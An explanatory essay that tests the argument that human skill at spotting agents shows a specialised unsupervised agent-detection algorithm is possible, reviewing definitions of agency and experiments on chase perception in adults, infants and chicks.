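# Can the human ability to identify agents in complex data be reproduced in a specialised algorithm?

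## The argument that human ability shows an algorithm is possible

Agent detection is the task of deciding whether data contains an agent and, if so, which part of the data is the agent. An agent here is a system that pursues outcomes and adjusts its behaviour according to how its actions affect them. On most accounts, people, mice and firms are agents and rocks are not. Humans detect agents constantly and with little effort. They see one dot on a screen as chasing another, and they can often tell what a moving shape is trying to do. Some researchers would like a program that does the same for data no human can read at a glance. One argument that such a program should be possible is that people can already detect agents.

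In its simplest form, the task is to work out which columns in a table of numbers together form an agent. Each row is a moment in the history of a simulated world, and each column is a quantity recorded from it, such as a position, a room temperature, the charge of a battery or the state of a creature's memory. The data are unlabelled, meaning that the columns have no headings and nothing else indicates what a variable stands for or which entity it belongs to. Headings would make the task nearly trivial, because a name like "player1_position" shows both that there is a player and that the number belongs to it.

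Whoever runs the simulation could restore the column headings, but Gunnar Zarncke, a software architect who heads aintelope, a German nonprofit for AI alignment research, wants to do without them because headings reflect the assumptions of the person who wrote them. Someone who labels the columns has already decided what the agents are and will find only those. Zarncke made this case in "Unsupervised Agent Discovery", a post on the forum LessWrong dated 22 December 2025. He worries about agents that do not fit human intuitions. For example, a system built around a large language model can run on several computers at once and depend on human operators for some of its functions, so it has no body to point to, but it may still be powerful. He thinks overlooking an agent is more dangerous than seeing one too many. The title of his February 2026 post, "Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?", shows how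 different the candidates may be from animals and robots.

Foresight Institute has since backed Zarncke's project in Berlin. Its entry for the project, *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2026), describes a method that would find agents inside complex systems without assuming them in advance, and would let regulators detect agents without relying on the designers' own descriptions. Muppidi (2025) had already used the phrase "unsupervised agent discovery" for finding agents in raw perceptual data, in the Harvard bachelor's thesis *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*.

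### Four premises

Zarncke's post comes with a program that groups columns by how much information they share, then tests each group for a boundary. He says it does not yet find agents in real-world data. He also worries that the calculation may be infeasible, because the number of possible groupings grows very quickly as columns are added (100 columns have more than 10^30 subsets). He answers this worry with an "existence proof": people "have learned to identify agents in complex data fairly effectively", so a specialised algorithm should be able to do the same. An existence proof here means an argument that something is possible because an instance of it already exists. A specialised algorithm is a program built only to detect agents, as opposed to a general intelligence that can also do it.

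He calls this his current argument and does not develop it further. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises:

1. People identify agents in complex data reliably.
2. The brain does so by a physical computation, with limited time and energy.
3. That computation is separable from the rest of human knowledge, so that someone could write it, or train it, as a specialised program.
4. The data for which anyone wants the program resemble the data on which people succeed.

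"Reliably" in premise 1 is stronger than Zarncke's "fairly effectively", and he says in the same post that human intuitions attribute agency where there is none. He wants the program because human judgement misses certain agents, which is in some tension with using human judgement as evidence that the program can exist. The two are compatible, since people can be very good at recognising agency in animals and poor at recognising it in markets. But premise 1 then holds only for some kinds of data, and the argument needs premise 4 to extend the conclusion to the kinds where people fail.

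Few would dispute premise 2, and it helps answer the infeasibility worry. If the only way to find an agent were to test every subset of the variables, no brain could do it, so the brain must use a method that takes less computation. That method may not work everywhere, because it may rely on shortcuts that suit the scenes people usually meet and fail elsewhere. Human success therefore shows that the cases people solve can be solved with little computation, but not that the hardest cases can.

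Premise 3 is less secure. Zarncke's example of a simulated world is Smallville, a small virtual town in which language models control the inhabitants. An observer of events there draws on a lifetime of knowledge about breakfast, jobs and parties. A small core of the ability, some sensitivity to pursuit or avoidance, might still work without that knowledge. But most of the performance may depend on it, in which case the human example supports the possibility of a general intelligence that detects agents and is little help to an engineer who wants a compact program.

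As for premise 4, Zarncke notes that people can usually tell what the agents in a simulation are doing "if the variables are properly labeled", but the program gets no labels. He adds in a footnote that humans check whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades. This is an intervention, a change made from outside to see what else changes, and it can't be done on a recorded table. So the human case differs from the program's in at least two ways, apart from the size or strangeness of the data.

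### What an existence proof leaves open

People once argued in the same way that birds showed flying machines were possible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), accepted that a model bird would fly if it weighed no more than the real bird and moved its wings in the same way, but he denied that this showed a machine could carry a man. If a machine is doubled in every dimension, its weight increases 2³ = 8 times but its wing area only 2² = 4 times, so each square metre of wing must hold up twice the load. He observed that the largest flying animal, the condor, weighs much less than a man. He also thought muscle was more versatile than any motor yet discovered. Unless a new metal or a new force was discovered, he expected the first successful flying machine to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

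Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* had reached much the same conclusion decades earlier. It called flight "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" because there was no material as strong and light as a goose quill.

The Wright brothers proved Newcomb's forecast wrong almost at once by flying in 1903, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later contrasted his verdict with a long-distance flight by aeroplane. His point about birds was still sound. A bird shows only that flight is possible at a bird's weight and with a bird's muscles, so separate evidence was needed that a machine could carry a person. Engineers provided it using petrol engines and fixed wings, which no bird has.

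Each part of this story has a counterpart in agent detection. The number of variables corresponds to weight, since a method that works on a handful of moving shapes may fail on a thousand columns. General knowledge may turn out to correspond to muscle, as an ingredient that the living example has and the engineer lacks. A living example also doesn't provide a design. Even if the brain's computation takes few resources to run, evolution and years of childhood learning produced it, and the argument puts no limit on the work needed to find an equivalent program. The argument can also fail even if the program is possible, just as the aeroplane could be built without anyone first refuting Newcomb's arithmetic.

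### Presence, boundary and goal

An observer who says that one dot is chasing another has noticed that an agent is present, taken the dot to be that agent, and attributed to it the goal of catching the other dot. These are separate tasks. A biologist, for example, may be sure that an unfamiliar sea creature is an animal and that the shell is part of it, without knowing what it is trying to do.

On a screen, the boundary is already given, because whoever drew the display made the dot a single object. In the table, nobody has grouped the columns, and one creature may occupy eleven of them scattered among four hundred. Evidence from moving dots therefore bears mainly on presence and goal, while much of the difficulty of unlabelled data lies in finding the boundary. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) gives a working definition of an agent as a distinguished entity that sits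 inside a strictly larger system and exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. Applying this definition means starting with entities and asking which of them have the three properties. A table without headings contains no entities to start with, so a program has to propose a group of columns before it can test the group, and it must search for presence and boundary together.

It can be hard to say where an agent ends, even with full information. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. Where the boundary is drawn can matter for safety. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on finding agents by causal experiments, discusses a common design of learning program in which an "actor" picks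 actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward. A model that treats the actor and critic as two agents, or a coarser one that treats them as a single agent, describes the system correctly.

Behaviour alone never singles out an agent's goal, a difficulty that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (the recovery of goals from behaviour) identified early. The hypothesis that the agent's reward is zero whatever happens fits any behaviour perfectly, because every course of action is then optimal. Abel and colleagues add that an observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of doing so. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Humans presumably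 use many such principles, which is one more reason to expect premise 3 to be harder to defend for goals than for an agent's mere presence.

### Standards for a right answer

Premise 1 says that people succeed, and success needs a standard. Three are in use, and they can disagree.

One is the record of how the data were generated. Whoever wrote a simulation knows which columns belong to which simulated creature, and can mark an answer right or wrong without relying on anyone's impressions. This is the cleanest form of ground truth, meaning a right answer known independently of the judgement under test. But the record can include a pattern that no observer could recover from the data. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) printed six rectangles of 900 dots with one program, which made a row of black bars by laying down ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. He varied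 only the amount of random noise. One rectangle is so noisy that nobody could tell it from pure chance, and describing it as "bars, with the following exceptions" takes no fewer symbols than listing all the dots. Noise can make a simulated agent unrecoverable in the same way, and it would be unfair to count that as a miss against a person or a program.

The second standard is agreement among human observers, which is often the only one available for film or natural scenes. It makes premise 1 true almost by definition, because whatever most observers report counts as correct. It also cannot confirm agents that human intuition overlooks, which Zarncke wants the program to find. Observers may also agree that an agent is present but agree on little else about it. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of an ant colony, which adapts when someone moves its food and finds another route when someone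 blocks its path. By most definitions the colony is an agent of some kind. An economist might describe it as a market in which pheromone trails act as prices.

The remaining option is a formal definition, and Kenton and colleagues supply the one closest to the sense of "agent" used above. They define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing actions if those actions had different effects. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the chance that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of this change and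 starts heading left has shown that it was acting to get the cheese. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because widening the pipe doesn't change the rock.

The definition has some surprising results. An ordinary thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The definition is also hard to apply to the table of numbers, because it depends on what the system would do if the world changed. Kenton and colleagues assume that the investigator can run experiments to find this out, and leave the discovery of agents from observation alone to future work. Rival definitions avoid this problem but have others. Orseau and colleagues, for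 instance, call a system an agent if an objective gives a compressed description of its behaviour. Applying that definition requires only a record of what the system did but, as Kenton and colleagues object, it may count the rock as an agent.

They also concede that their results depend on which variables the investigator puts in the model. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that four judgements depend on prior commitments, which they call a reference frame: where a system's boundary lies, whether the system is the source of its own actions, whether it meaningfully pursues a goal and whether it adapts. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to a perspective and could no longer serve as an objective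 feature of a system. If that is right, the table contains no correct answer for a program to find.

### The intentional stance

Much earlier, Dennett (1981) had taken a position between these two in *True Believers*, which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its material make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent: we work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett claims that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. For agent detection,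 this means that we are justified in calling something an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour.

With people, animals and chess computers, the strategy yields predictions that no other practical method gives. Dennett considers the objection that it works on anything. A lectern, for example, could be described as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that this description predicts nothing new, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move.

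A harder objection concerns the word "practical". Martians who could calculate human behaviour particle by particle would need the intentional stance for a stockbroker no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. The broker would then seem to be an agent for humans but a mere mechanism for Martians. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which the broker orders 500 shares, yet fail to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He holds that anyone is free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective matter.

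This answers much of the charge that agency is only a matter of perspective. A group of columns in the table is an agent to the extent that treating it as pursuing something predicts the later rows better, or more economically, than other descriptions do, and anyone can measure that. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing among frames. But on this view no hidden fact can overrule the predictions, so a single answer isn't guaranteed. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person may do equally well, and he counts the tie as an objective fact too. He also doesn't say how much predictive gain is enough, so anyone who builds a detector still has to pick a threshold.

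It also separates whether an agent exists from whether anyone can see it, which matters for premise 4. In *Real Patterns* Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone can think of that description. The black bars in his cleaner rectangles are easy to see because the human visual system has machinery for edges and contrasts. If the 900 dots of a noisier rectangle, in which people can still see the bars, were split into groups of four and each group written as a hexadecimal digit, a reader would struggle to tell the string from a random one, though the dots would be the same. The table of unlabelled numbers is much more like that string than like the picture. People who immediately spot a chase on a screen might find nothing in the same chase written as coordinates, and their success with the picture would then be evidence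 about a program that receives pictures.

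## Experiments on spotting agents when the right answer is known

The idea that people identify agents reliably (premise 1) owes much of its appeal to a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about near a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. Nearly all of them wrote about living beings, usually people, and only one described the film in purely geometric terms. Most people who watch it today see the same sort of drama, even when they know the characters are only shapes.

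These descriptions show that the impression is vivid and that viewers share it, but not that it is accurate. The triangles had no intentions, so nobody could mark the stories right or wrong. The closest thing to a right answer was the story the film-makers had in mind, and agreement with it mostly shows that they were good animators. Heider and Simmel also had no comparison film of shapes drifting aimlessly. Only a display without agents can produce a false alarm (a report of an agent that isn't there), so a viewer who sees an agent in every moving shape would have done as well as a careful observer. Studies that ask people to rate how alive a shape looks have the same weakness.

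### A chase that observers can miss

*The psychophysics of chasing* (Gao, Newman and Scholl, 2009) tested people's perception of chasing with a task that has right and wrong answers. In this task, called Find-the-Chase, several identical discs move around a screen. On some trials one disc, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", while the rest move at random. The observer reports whether there was a chase. Because the discs look alike, observers can use only their motion to decide.

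A disc that steers towards something may move differently from one that wanders, for instance by turning less often, and observers could learn to spot this without seeing a chase. In the trials without a chase, Gao, Newman and Scholl therefore kept the wolf but had it pursue an invisible sheep. It moved as it did in the chase trials but followed no visible disc, so observers could do well only by relating one disc's motion to another's.

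The researchers then varied what they call chasing subtlety, the largest angle allowed between the wolf's heading and the straight line to the sheep. At 0 degrees the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees it may head up to 30 degrees to either side of that line. At 90 degrees it may go sideways, and beyond that some of its moves take it away from the sheep.

Accuracy fell quickly as chasing subtlety increased. Observers were right more than 85% of the time at 0 degrees, but they scored above 60% only at 0 and 30 degrees, and they were guessing at 120 and 150 degrees. We can estimate roughly how much pursuit they missed. When the wolf deviates by an angle φ, the share of its step that takes it towards the sheep is cos φ. If it picks its heading uniformly at random from the allowed range, the average of cos φ between −θ and θ is (sin θ)/θ, where θ is the chasing subtlety in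 radians.

| Chasing subtlety | Average progress towards the sheep, compared with a direct pursuer | Observers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | above 85% |
| 30° | 95% | above 60% |
| 60° | 83% | 60% at most |
| 90° | 64% | 60% at most |
| 120° | 41% | chance |
| 150° | 19% | chance |

On this estimate, a wolf at 60 degrees makes more than four-fifths of the progress of a perfect pursuer, yet observers have trouble detecting it. At 120 degrees, human observers did not detect the wolf at all, but its movement still favours the sheep's direction, and a computer that recorded enough steps could measure the bias.

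Gao, Newman and Scholl also tested whether such a wolf is still dangerous by making the participant the prey. In the Don't-Get-Caught task, the participant moves the sheep and tries to avoid a wolf that looks the same as every other disc. To escape, the participant must notice which disc is the pursuer. People managed this well when the wolf came straight at them. A wolf that strayed moderately from the direct line caught them more often, because it was still closing in but they no longer saw it as chasing. Failing to see this kind of pursuit is therefore a real miss, since the wolf can still catch the sheep.

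Observers can also miss a pursuit when it is intermittent. In *Chasing vs. stalking*, Gao and Scholl (2011) again had participants steer the sheep, but now the wolf sometimes stopped chasing and instead stood still, jiggled on the spot or moved at random. The other discs behaved in a similar way. Standing still and jiggling hardly impaired detection. Random movement impaired it a lot, but only when it came in long stretches. The loss of pursuit time can't explain this, because a wolf that is standing still isn't chasing either. Observers seem to treat a long stretch of random movement as evidence that the disc is not a pursuer, and a pause as no evidence either way.

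Like Heider and Simmel's triangles, the discs in these tasks have no intentions. Gao, Newman and Scholl acknowledge this, and they use "objective accuracy" to mean agreement with how the display was made, so a report of a chase is correct if the program steered one disc after another. This provides a clear ground truth about pursuit, but whether the pursuing disc is an agent depends on the definition. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, neither a heat-seeking disc nor an ordinary thermostat is an agent. The disc fails because it would keep issuing the same commands even if someone rewired it so that every command to go left took it right. Observers who find the wolf have correctly detected a kind of movement that agents often produce.

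### Movements made by people

Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, used movements with real intentions behind them. Two people in Berlin sat in separate rooms, and each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead on a shared screen. The software gave the arrowheads momentum and a top speed, so they moved somewhat like bodies. For each 90-second round, the researchers named one of six interactions for the pair to act out (chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing) but did not tell them how to do it. A third person watched from another room and guessed the interaction, and all three earned one Deutschmark for each correct guess.

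Twelve other adults then watched 40-second clips of these rounds and chose among the six labels. They were right 75% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. In an earlier study, where players were told how to carry out each intention and were offered no reward for success, observers were right only 49% of the time. Chasing was the easiest to recognise, at 88%, and guarding the hardest, at 63%. Observers mistook guarding for playing in 12 of 48 cases. They also mistook following for chasing in 7 of 48 cases, which is understandable because one arrowhead trails another in both.

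The 75% comes from observers who saw only the most readable tenth of the recordings. Ten groups of players had produced 40 recordings of each interaction, or 240 in all, and Barrett and colleagues kept the four of each kind that judges had already read most accurately. This is a reasonable way to show that motion alone can convey an intention, but it doesn't show how often ordinary movement does. The researchers had also asked the players in all 240 recordings to move in a way that outsiders could easily categorise, and paid them when it worked. Barrett and colleagues point out that the experiment could be viewed as a communication task. An animal stalking its prey, or a fraudster moving money, has an incentive to hide its intention.

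Observers also did not have to decide whether an agent was present, because they knew that there were two arrowheads and that both were acting with a purpose. The 75% therefore measures how well people tell one goal from another when they already know that agents are present and where each agent's boundary lies.

The players and observers all lived in Berlin, so they might have been using signals that only people familiar with the same cartoons and driving habits would understand. Barrett and colleagues tested this with 23 adults from the Shuar, who live by hunting and small-scale farming in the Ecuadorian Amazon. These participants had almost no experience of using computers, and many were surprised to see dots moving on a screen. The task was simpler than the first one, with 20-second clips of only four interactions and a choice between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. The Shuar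 scored 79% and a group of 40 German adults scored 80%. Both groups' most common error was to report playing when the interaction was something else. The researchers acknowledge that two cultures aren't enough to establish a universal ability, but the result makes it hard to attribute the skill to a shared German upbringing.

German children did much worse on the same two-choice task. Three-year-olds scored 52%, no better than guessing, and four- and five-year-olds scored 64% and 63%. Across the three ages, they got only 40% of the chases right. Barrett and colleagues suspect that vocabulary was the problem, because many of the children didn't know the word *verfolgen* ("pursue") and some asked what it meant. Vocabulary may not fully explain the result, since adults also did worse on chasing than on the other interactions in this shorter version, but a test that depends on verbal labels is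 still a poor measure of what small children can see.

The study's measurements are its most useful evidence on premise 3, which says that the ability can be separated from the rest of human knowledge. Chasing players moved at about 740 pixels per second on average, and following players at about 137. Fighters turned quickly and were often face to face. In the earlier work, simple rules based on such cues sorted the clips about as accurately as adults did. So nobody needs a lifetime of experience to tell these six interactions apart when they are acted out clearly. Barrett and colleagues leave open which cues people use.

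### Pursuers with no reason to be readable

Observers do much worse when the pursuer isn't paid to be understood. Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, also recorded people steering discs, but the player in charge of the wolf just tried to catch the sheep, while another player tried to keep it safe. Nineteen other discs, of the same size, colour and speed as the wolf, moved at random around them. The 81 observers who watched the recordings could tell which disc was the sheep, because it was green, and had to pick the wolf from 20 white discs. They chose correctly 27% of the time, compared with 46% when a computer had steered the wolf straight at the sheep.

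Guessing would give 5%, so people clearly can detect a human pursuer, but they still picked the wrong disc nearly three times out of four. The score isn't directly comparable with Barrett and colleagues' 75%, because the tasks and chance levels differ. A fairer comparison is within the study, where people spotted the simple program much more easily than the human. Most laboratory work on chasing has used such programs, which suggests that this work overstates how well people would do with real pursuers.

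Human players mix their strategies, so Ji and colleagues next compared three pure ones, each run by a program. One wolf headed directly for the sheep. Another predicted where the sheep was going and tried to intercept it. The third copied the sheep's movements, going left when the sheep went left, until the sheep came close, and then chased it directly. In simulations the direct wolf caught the sheep 38% of the time, the intercepting wolf 85% and the copying wolf 99%. Observers identified all three above chance, but the more successful a wolf was, the worse they were at spotting it.

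The catch rates depend on the set-up, in which the sheep was faster than the wolf and ran in circles around the edge of a walled arena. A wolf that copies its prey would do badly on an open plain. The detection result probably has a more general cause. The copying wolf often keeps its distance from the sheep or moves away from it, and Ji and colleagues think that observers take this as evidence against a chase, much as Gao and Scholl's participants did with long stretches of random movement. Some human players in pilot work even waited in ambush where they expected the sheep to pass. This behaviour is highly purposeful, but a viewer looking for one disc closing in on another will miss it.

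These experiments bear on premise 4, that the program's data will resemble the data on which people succeed. People missed pursuers that used a better strategy than heading straight for their target, and the agents Zarncke has in mind are more exotic.

### Adding more objects

In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, Meyerhoff, Huff and Schwan (2013) found that observers became slower and less accurate at detecting a chase as the number of objects on the screen increased. Each added object increased the search time twice as much as it did when observers had to find objects of the same colour. Meyerhoff and colleagues conclude that a chase doesn't pop out of a display, as a red dot does among any number of green ones, and that people find it by an effortful search through subsets of the objects. With all three of Ji and colleagues' programs, observers similarly identified the wolf more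 often among 10 distractors than among 19.

Such a search grows quickly with the number of discs if the sheep isn't marked. Any disc might be chasing any other, so n discs allow n(n − 1) possible chases, which is 20 for five discs and 380 for twenty. A table with 400 columns would allow 159,600, even if every column were a complete object, which it isn't.

Good human performance on small displays is therefore no reason to expect it on large ones. But the slowdown reflects human limits more than the difficulty of the problem, because a person can attend to only a few moving objects at once, while a computer can check 159,600 pairs for pursuit very quickly. Chasing experiments don't involve Zarncke's harder problem, the number of possible groups of columns.

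Nobody yet knows how people carry out the search. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the mechanisms as poorly understood and aims to test a computational model based on attention. Until the mechanisms are known, premise 3 has to rest on how well programs perform, not on a description of what the brain computes.

### Shapes that face their target

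Shapes with a front and a back give observers something else to go on, and it can mislead them. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010), in *The wolfpack effect*, filled a display with dart-like shapes that moved at random but always pointed at one moving disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc as a pack. Discs with two dots for eyes produced the same impression. The effect also changed what people did. They became worse at detecting real pursuit, and when they steered a disc through the display themselves they avoided the shapes that were facing it. The cue makes sense in nature, since a predator circling its prey may keep looking at it without moving towards it. On the screen it was worthless, and observers couldn't ignore it. (Other ways in which people see agents that aren't there come up in a later section.)

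A cue can also make a shape seem more alive without helping people detect a chase. In *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection*, Kawabe (2025) first asked 187 people online to rate a wandering triangle with two dots on it. When the dots looked like eyes on the side facing the direction of travel, people rated the triangle as more like a live animal and its movement as more intentional. Kawabe then had 22 observers watch a green disc and eight triangles for three seconds and report whether one of the triangles was chasing the disc, which happened in half the trials. Whether the triangles appeared to look at the disc or away from it made no measurable difference to how well the observers did.

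Observers did slightly worse when the eyes were near the pointed corner, whichever way the triangle faced, but Kawabe calls the difference minimal and advises caution. With so few observers, the experiment could also have missed a weak effect of the direction the triangle faced.

This result seems hard to reconcile with the wolfpack effect. In one of Kawabe's conditions, every triangle pointed at the disc, which should have made a real chase harder to detect if the earlier findings applied. It didn't, possibly because the chases were different. Kawabe's pursuer retraced the disc's path 1.5 seconds later, whereas a heat-seeking wolf heads for its target's current position. Something that makes a shape look more alive doesn't necessarily help people find the shape that is chasing. Many experiments on moving shapes have measured only ratings, so they provide little evidence about whether people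 detect agents reliably.

### Pursuit or correlation

A pursuer's movements depend on its target's. Observers in all these tasks may have been detecting only that dependence and calling it "chasing". This would support the approach of a program such as Zarncke's, which groups columns by how much information they share, because people would be doing something similar by eye.

Gao, Newman and Scholl tested whether observers rely on correlated movement to detect chasing. In one experiment, a disc responded to the sheep as closely as a wolf does, but steered towards the mirror image of the sheep's position instead of the sheep itself. The two discs' movements were as strongly correlated as in a chase, but neither disc appeared to be chasing the other. Observers scored 64.0% at detecting this relation, compared with 86.7% for chasing. If they had been relying on correlation, the two scores should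 have been about the same.

Ji and colleagues put a similar disc into their displays as a decoy. It used the same strategy as the real wolf but chased an invisible, mirrored sheep. When observers picked a wrong disc, they picked the decoy only 0.55% of the time. If their errors had been random, they would have picked it roughly 5% to 9% of the time, so something about the decoy put them off beyond mere indifference to the correlation. Ji and colleagues suggest that distance put them off, because a disc that chases a mirror image almost always stays far from the real sheep.

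Distance could also explain part of Gao, Newman and Scholl's mirror result, but a comparison with chases played backwards rules it out as the full explanation. A reversed film keeps the same discs, speeds and distance between wolf and sheep in every frame, but the wolf moves away from the sheep where it originally closed in. Accuracy was 69.7% for the reversed films and 81.9% for the originals. Observers evidently use whether the distance is growing or shrinking, as well as the distance itself.

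Observers also need to see both the pursuer and its target. When Ji and colleagues removed the sheep from the display and left everything else as it was, 45 observers did no better than chance at finding the wolf. The other discs were chasing invisible targets of their own, so little set the wolf apart. An agent in a table of recorded numbers could easily be just as hard to find if whoever chose the columns left out the thing it was pursuing.

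The mirror experiment limits what we can conclude from people's success at spotting agents. The information that two variables share stays the same when one is replaced by its mirror image, so a program that measured only shared information would give the chase and the mirrored version the same score and could not distinguish pursuit from its mirror image. People find the chase much easier to detect. They reliably detect a small set of visible movements, above all one object closing in on another among a handful of objects that are already separate, and are considerably worse at detecting other forms of statistical dependence.

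## Infants and animals that respond to signs of agency

Newborns, chicks and spiders are useful test cases because they respond to some of the same movements as human adults do, but with very little experience or far fewer neurons. Adults who spot a chase on a screen have watched people and animals move for decades. If the ability depended on all that experience, an engineer could hardly separate it from the rest of human knowledge, as premise 3 requires. If it needed a human-sized brain, premise 2 would still be true, but the limit on computation would be too high to reassure anyone worried about how much computing power the algorithm would need.

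### Newborns, and chicks raised in the dark

An object that starts moving without a push, or changes speed without touching anything, is probably alive. Psychologists call such signs animacy cues. *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of whether babies notice these cues from birth. The researchers showed 48 newborns, less than two days old on average, two moving objects side by side. One kept a constant speed and the other changed speed abruptly, in one of four ways.

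| How the object's speed changed | Babies | Share of looking time spent on that object |
|---|---|---|
| Speeded up | 12 | 47.8% |
| Slowed down | 11 | 49.4% |
| Speeded up, then slowed down | 13 | 55.1% |
| Slowed down, then speeded up | 12 | 49.3% |

Only the third pattern attracted the babies, with 11 of the 13 who saw it preferring it. The evidence is fairly weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in any one experiment, and the researchers ran four. But Di Giorgio and colleagues had reason to expect this result, because the same sequence looks alive to adults and attracts chicks. An earlier experiment in their laboratory had also found that newborns prefer an object that visibly starts from rest to one already moving when it appears.

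The babies had been able to see for between 12 hours and almost six days, so they might have learned the preference by watching the people around them. Researchers can't raise babies in darkness to rule this out, but they can test chicks this way because chicks walk and see well soon after hatching. In *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019) incubated eggs in the dark and kept the chicks there until the test. The test display was the first thing the chicks saw, so any preference they showed could not have come from earlier visual experience.

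Each chick stood in a running wheel between two screens. A red disc crossed one screen at a constant 4.6 centimetres per second. The disc on the other screen started at 3.4, jumped to 19.6 for the middle third of its route and then dropped back, so its average speed was the same. The 88 chicks that moved covered an average of 59% of their distance towards the disc that changed speed (no preference would be 50%). In earlier control experiments, the preference disappeared when an obstacle hid the moment of the change, so chicks seem to respond to the change itself. The preference also disappears with age. Another 51 chicks, which spent three days in the dark before their test, had no preference (49%), although they ran further than the younger ones.

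A figure like 59% measures preference, not accuracy. A chick could tell the two discs apart every time and still be only slightly more drawn to one of them. The experiment shows that an untaught brain makes the distinction, but not how reliably it does so.

Chicks also respond to more complex movement. When small lights mark the joints of an animal walking in the dark, the dots move in a distinctive way because two joints on the same bone always stay the same distance apart. Researchers call this biological motion. In Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato's *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), chicks hatched in darkness approached such displays in preference to other moving dots. They approached the dots of a walking cat as readily as those of a hen, so they could detect an animal without knowing anything about what it wanted.

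Other abilities may not be inborn. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) reports one negative result. According to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022), nobody yet knows whether animals detect chasing innately or have to learn it. This gap is important because chasing is the cue that adults handle best in the experiments with known answers.

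Di Giorgio and colleagues favour an account in which babies are born with a few simple biases that direct their attention to living things, and develop the rest of the ability through general learning. If so, premise 3 holds for the biases, which work before the infant has any knowledge to draw on, but it may not hold for the mature ability, which would come mostly from a system that also learns about everything else.

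### Infants' expectations about goals

By the end of their first year, infants seem to expect a moving object to take a sensible route to its goal. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Csibra, a co-author, also describes the experiment in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). The 12-month-olds watched a ball repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach another ball, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the obstacle. In one test film the ball made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other it went straight to its target, which the infants had not seen it do before.

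Infants looked longer at the unnecessary jump than at the straight path, though the straight path should have surprised them more if they had merely memorised the movement. A later study found the same at nine months. Other infants watched the same two test films after first seeing the ball jump with the obstacle behind it, so that the jump was pointless from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump. This rules out the explanation that infants simply expect everything to move in a straight line, because the jump would then have surprised both groups.

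Twelve-month-olds can also work out a goal they never see achieved. In another of Csibra's animations, a small ball went through a gap in a barrier, and a larger ball that was too big to fit went around the barrier after it. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. In a second test, the small ball stopped, and infants looked longer if the large ball went past it than if the large ball stopped beside it.

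In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether younger infants connect a reach with the object reached for. Six-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either to the old place for the new toy or to the new place for the old toy. Infants looked longer when it took the new toy, as if they had expected the hand to reach for the same toy as before. Csibra points out that they may only have associated the hand with the toy, without understanding the reach as a means of getting it. The jumping ball, by contrast, requires them to relate a movement to both its result and the obstacles in the way.

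All these results depend on looking time. As *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains, infants form an expectation during the repeated event, and a longer look at one of the test events shows that they can tell the two apart. It doesn't show what they were thinking. The 1995 paper claimed that infants take Dennett's intentional stance, but Csibra now prefers a more modest reading, the teleological stance. On this reading, infants connect an action, its surroundings and its end state by checking that the action is an efficient way to reach that end in those surroundings. They don't have to attribute beliefs or desires to the ball.

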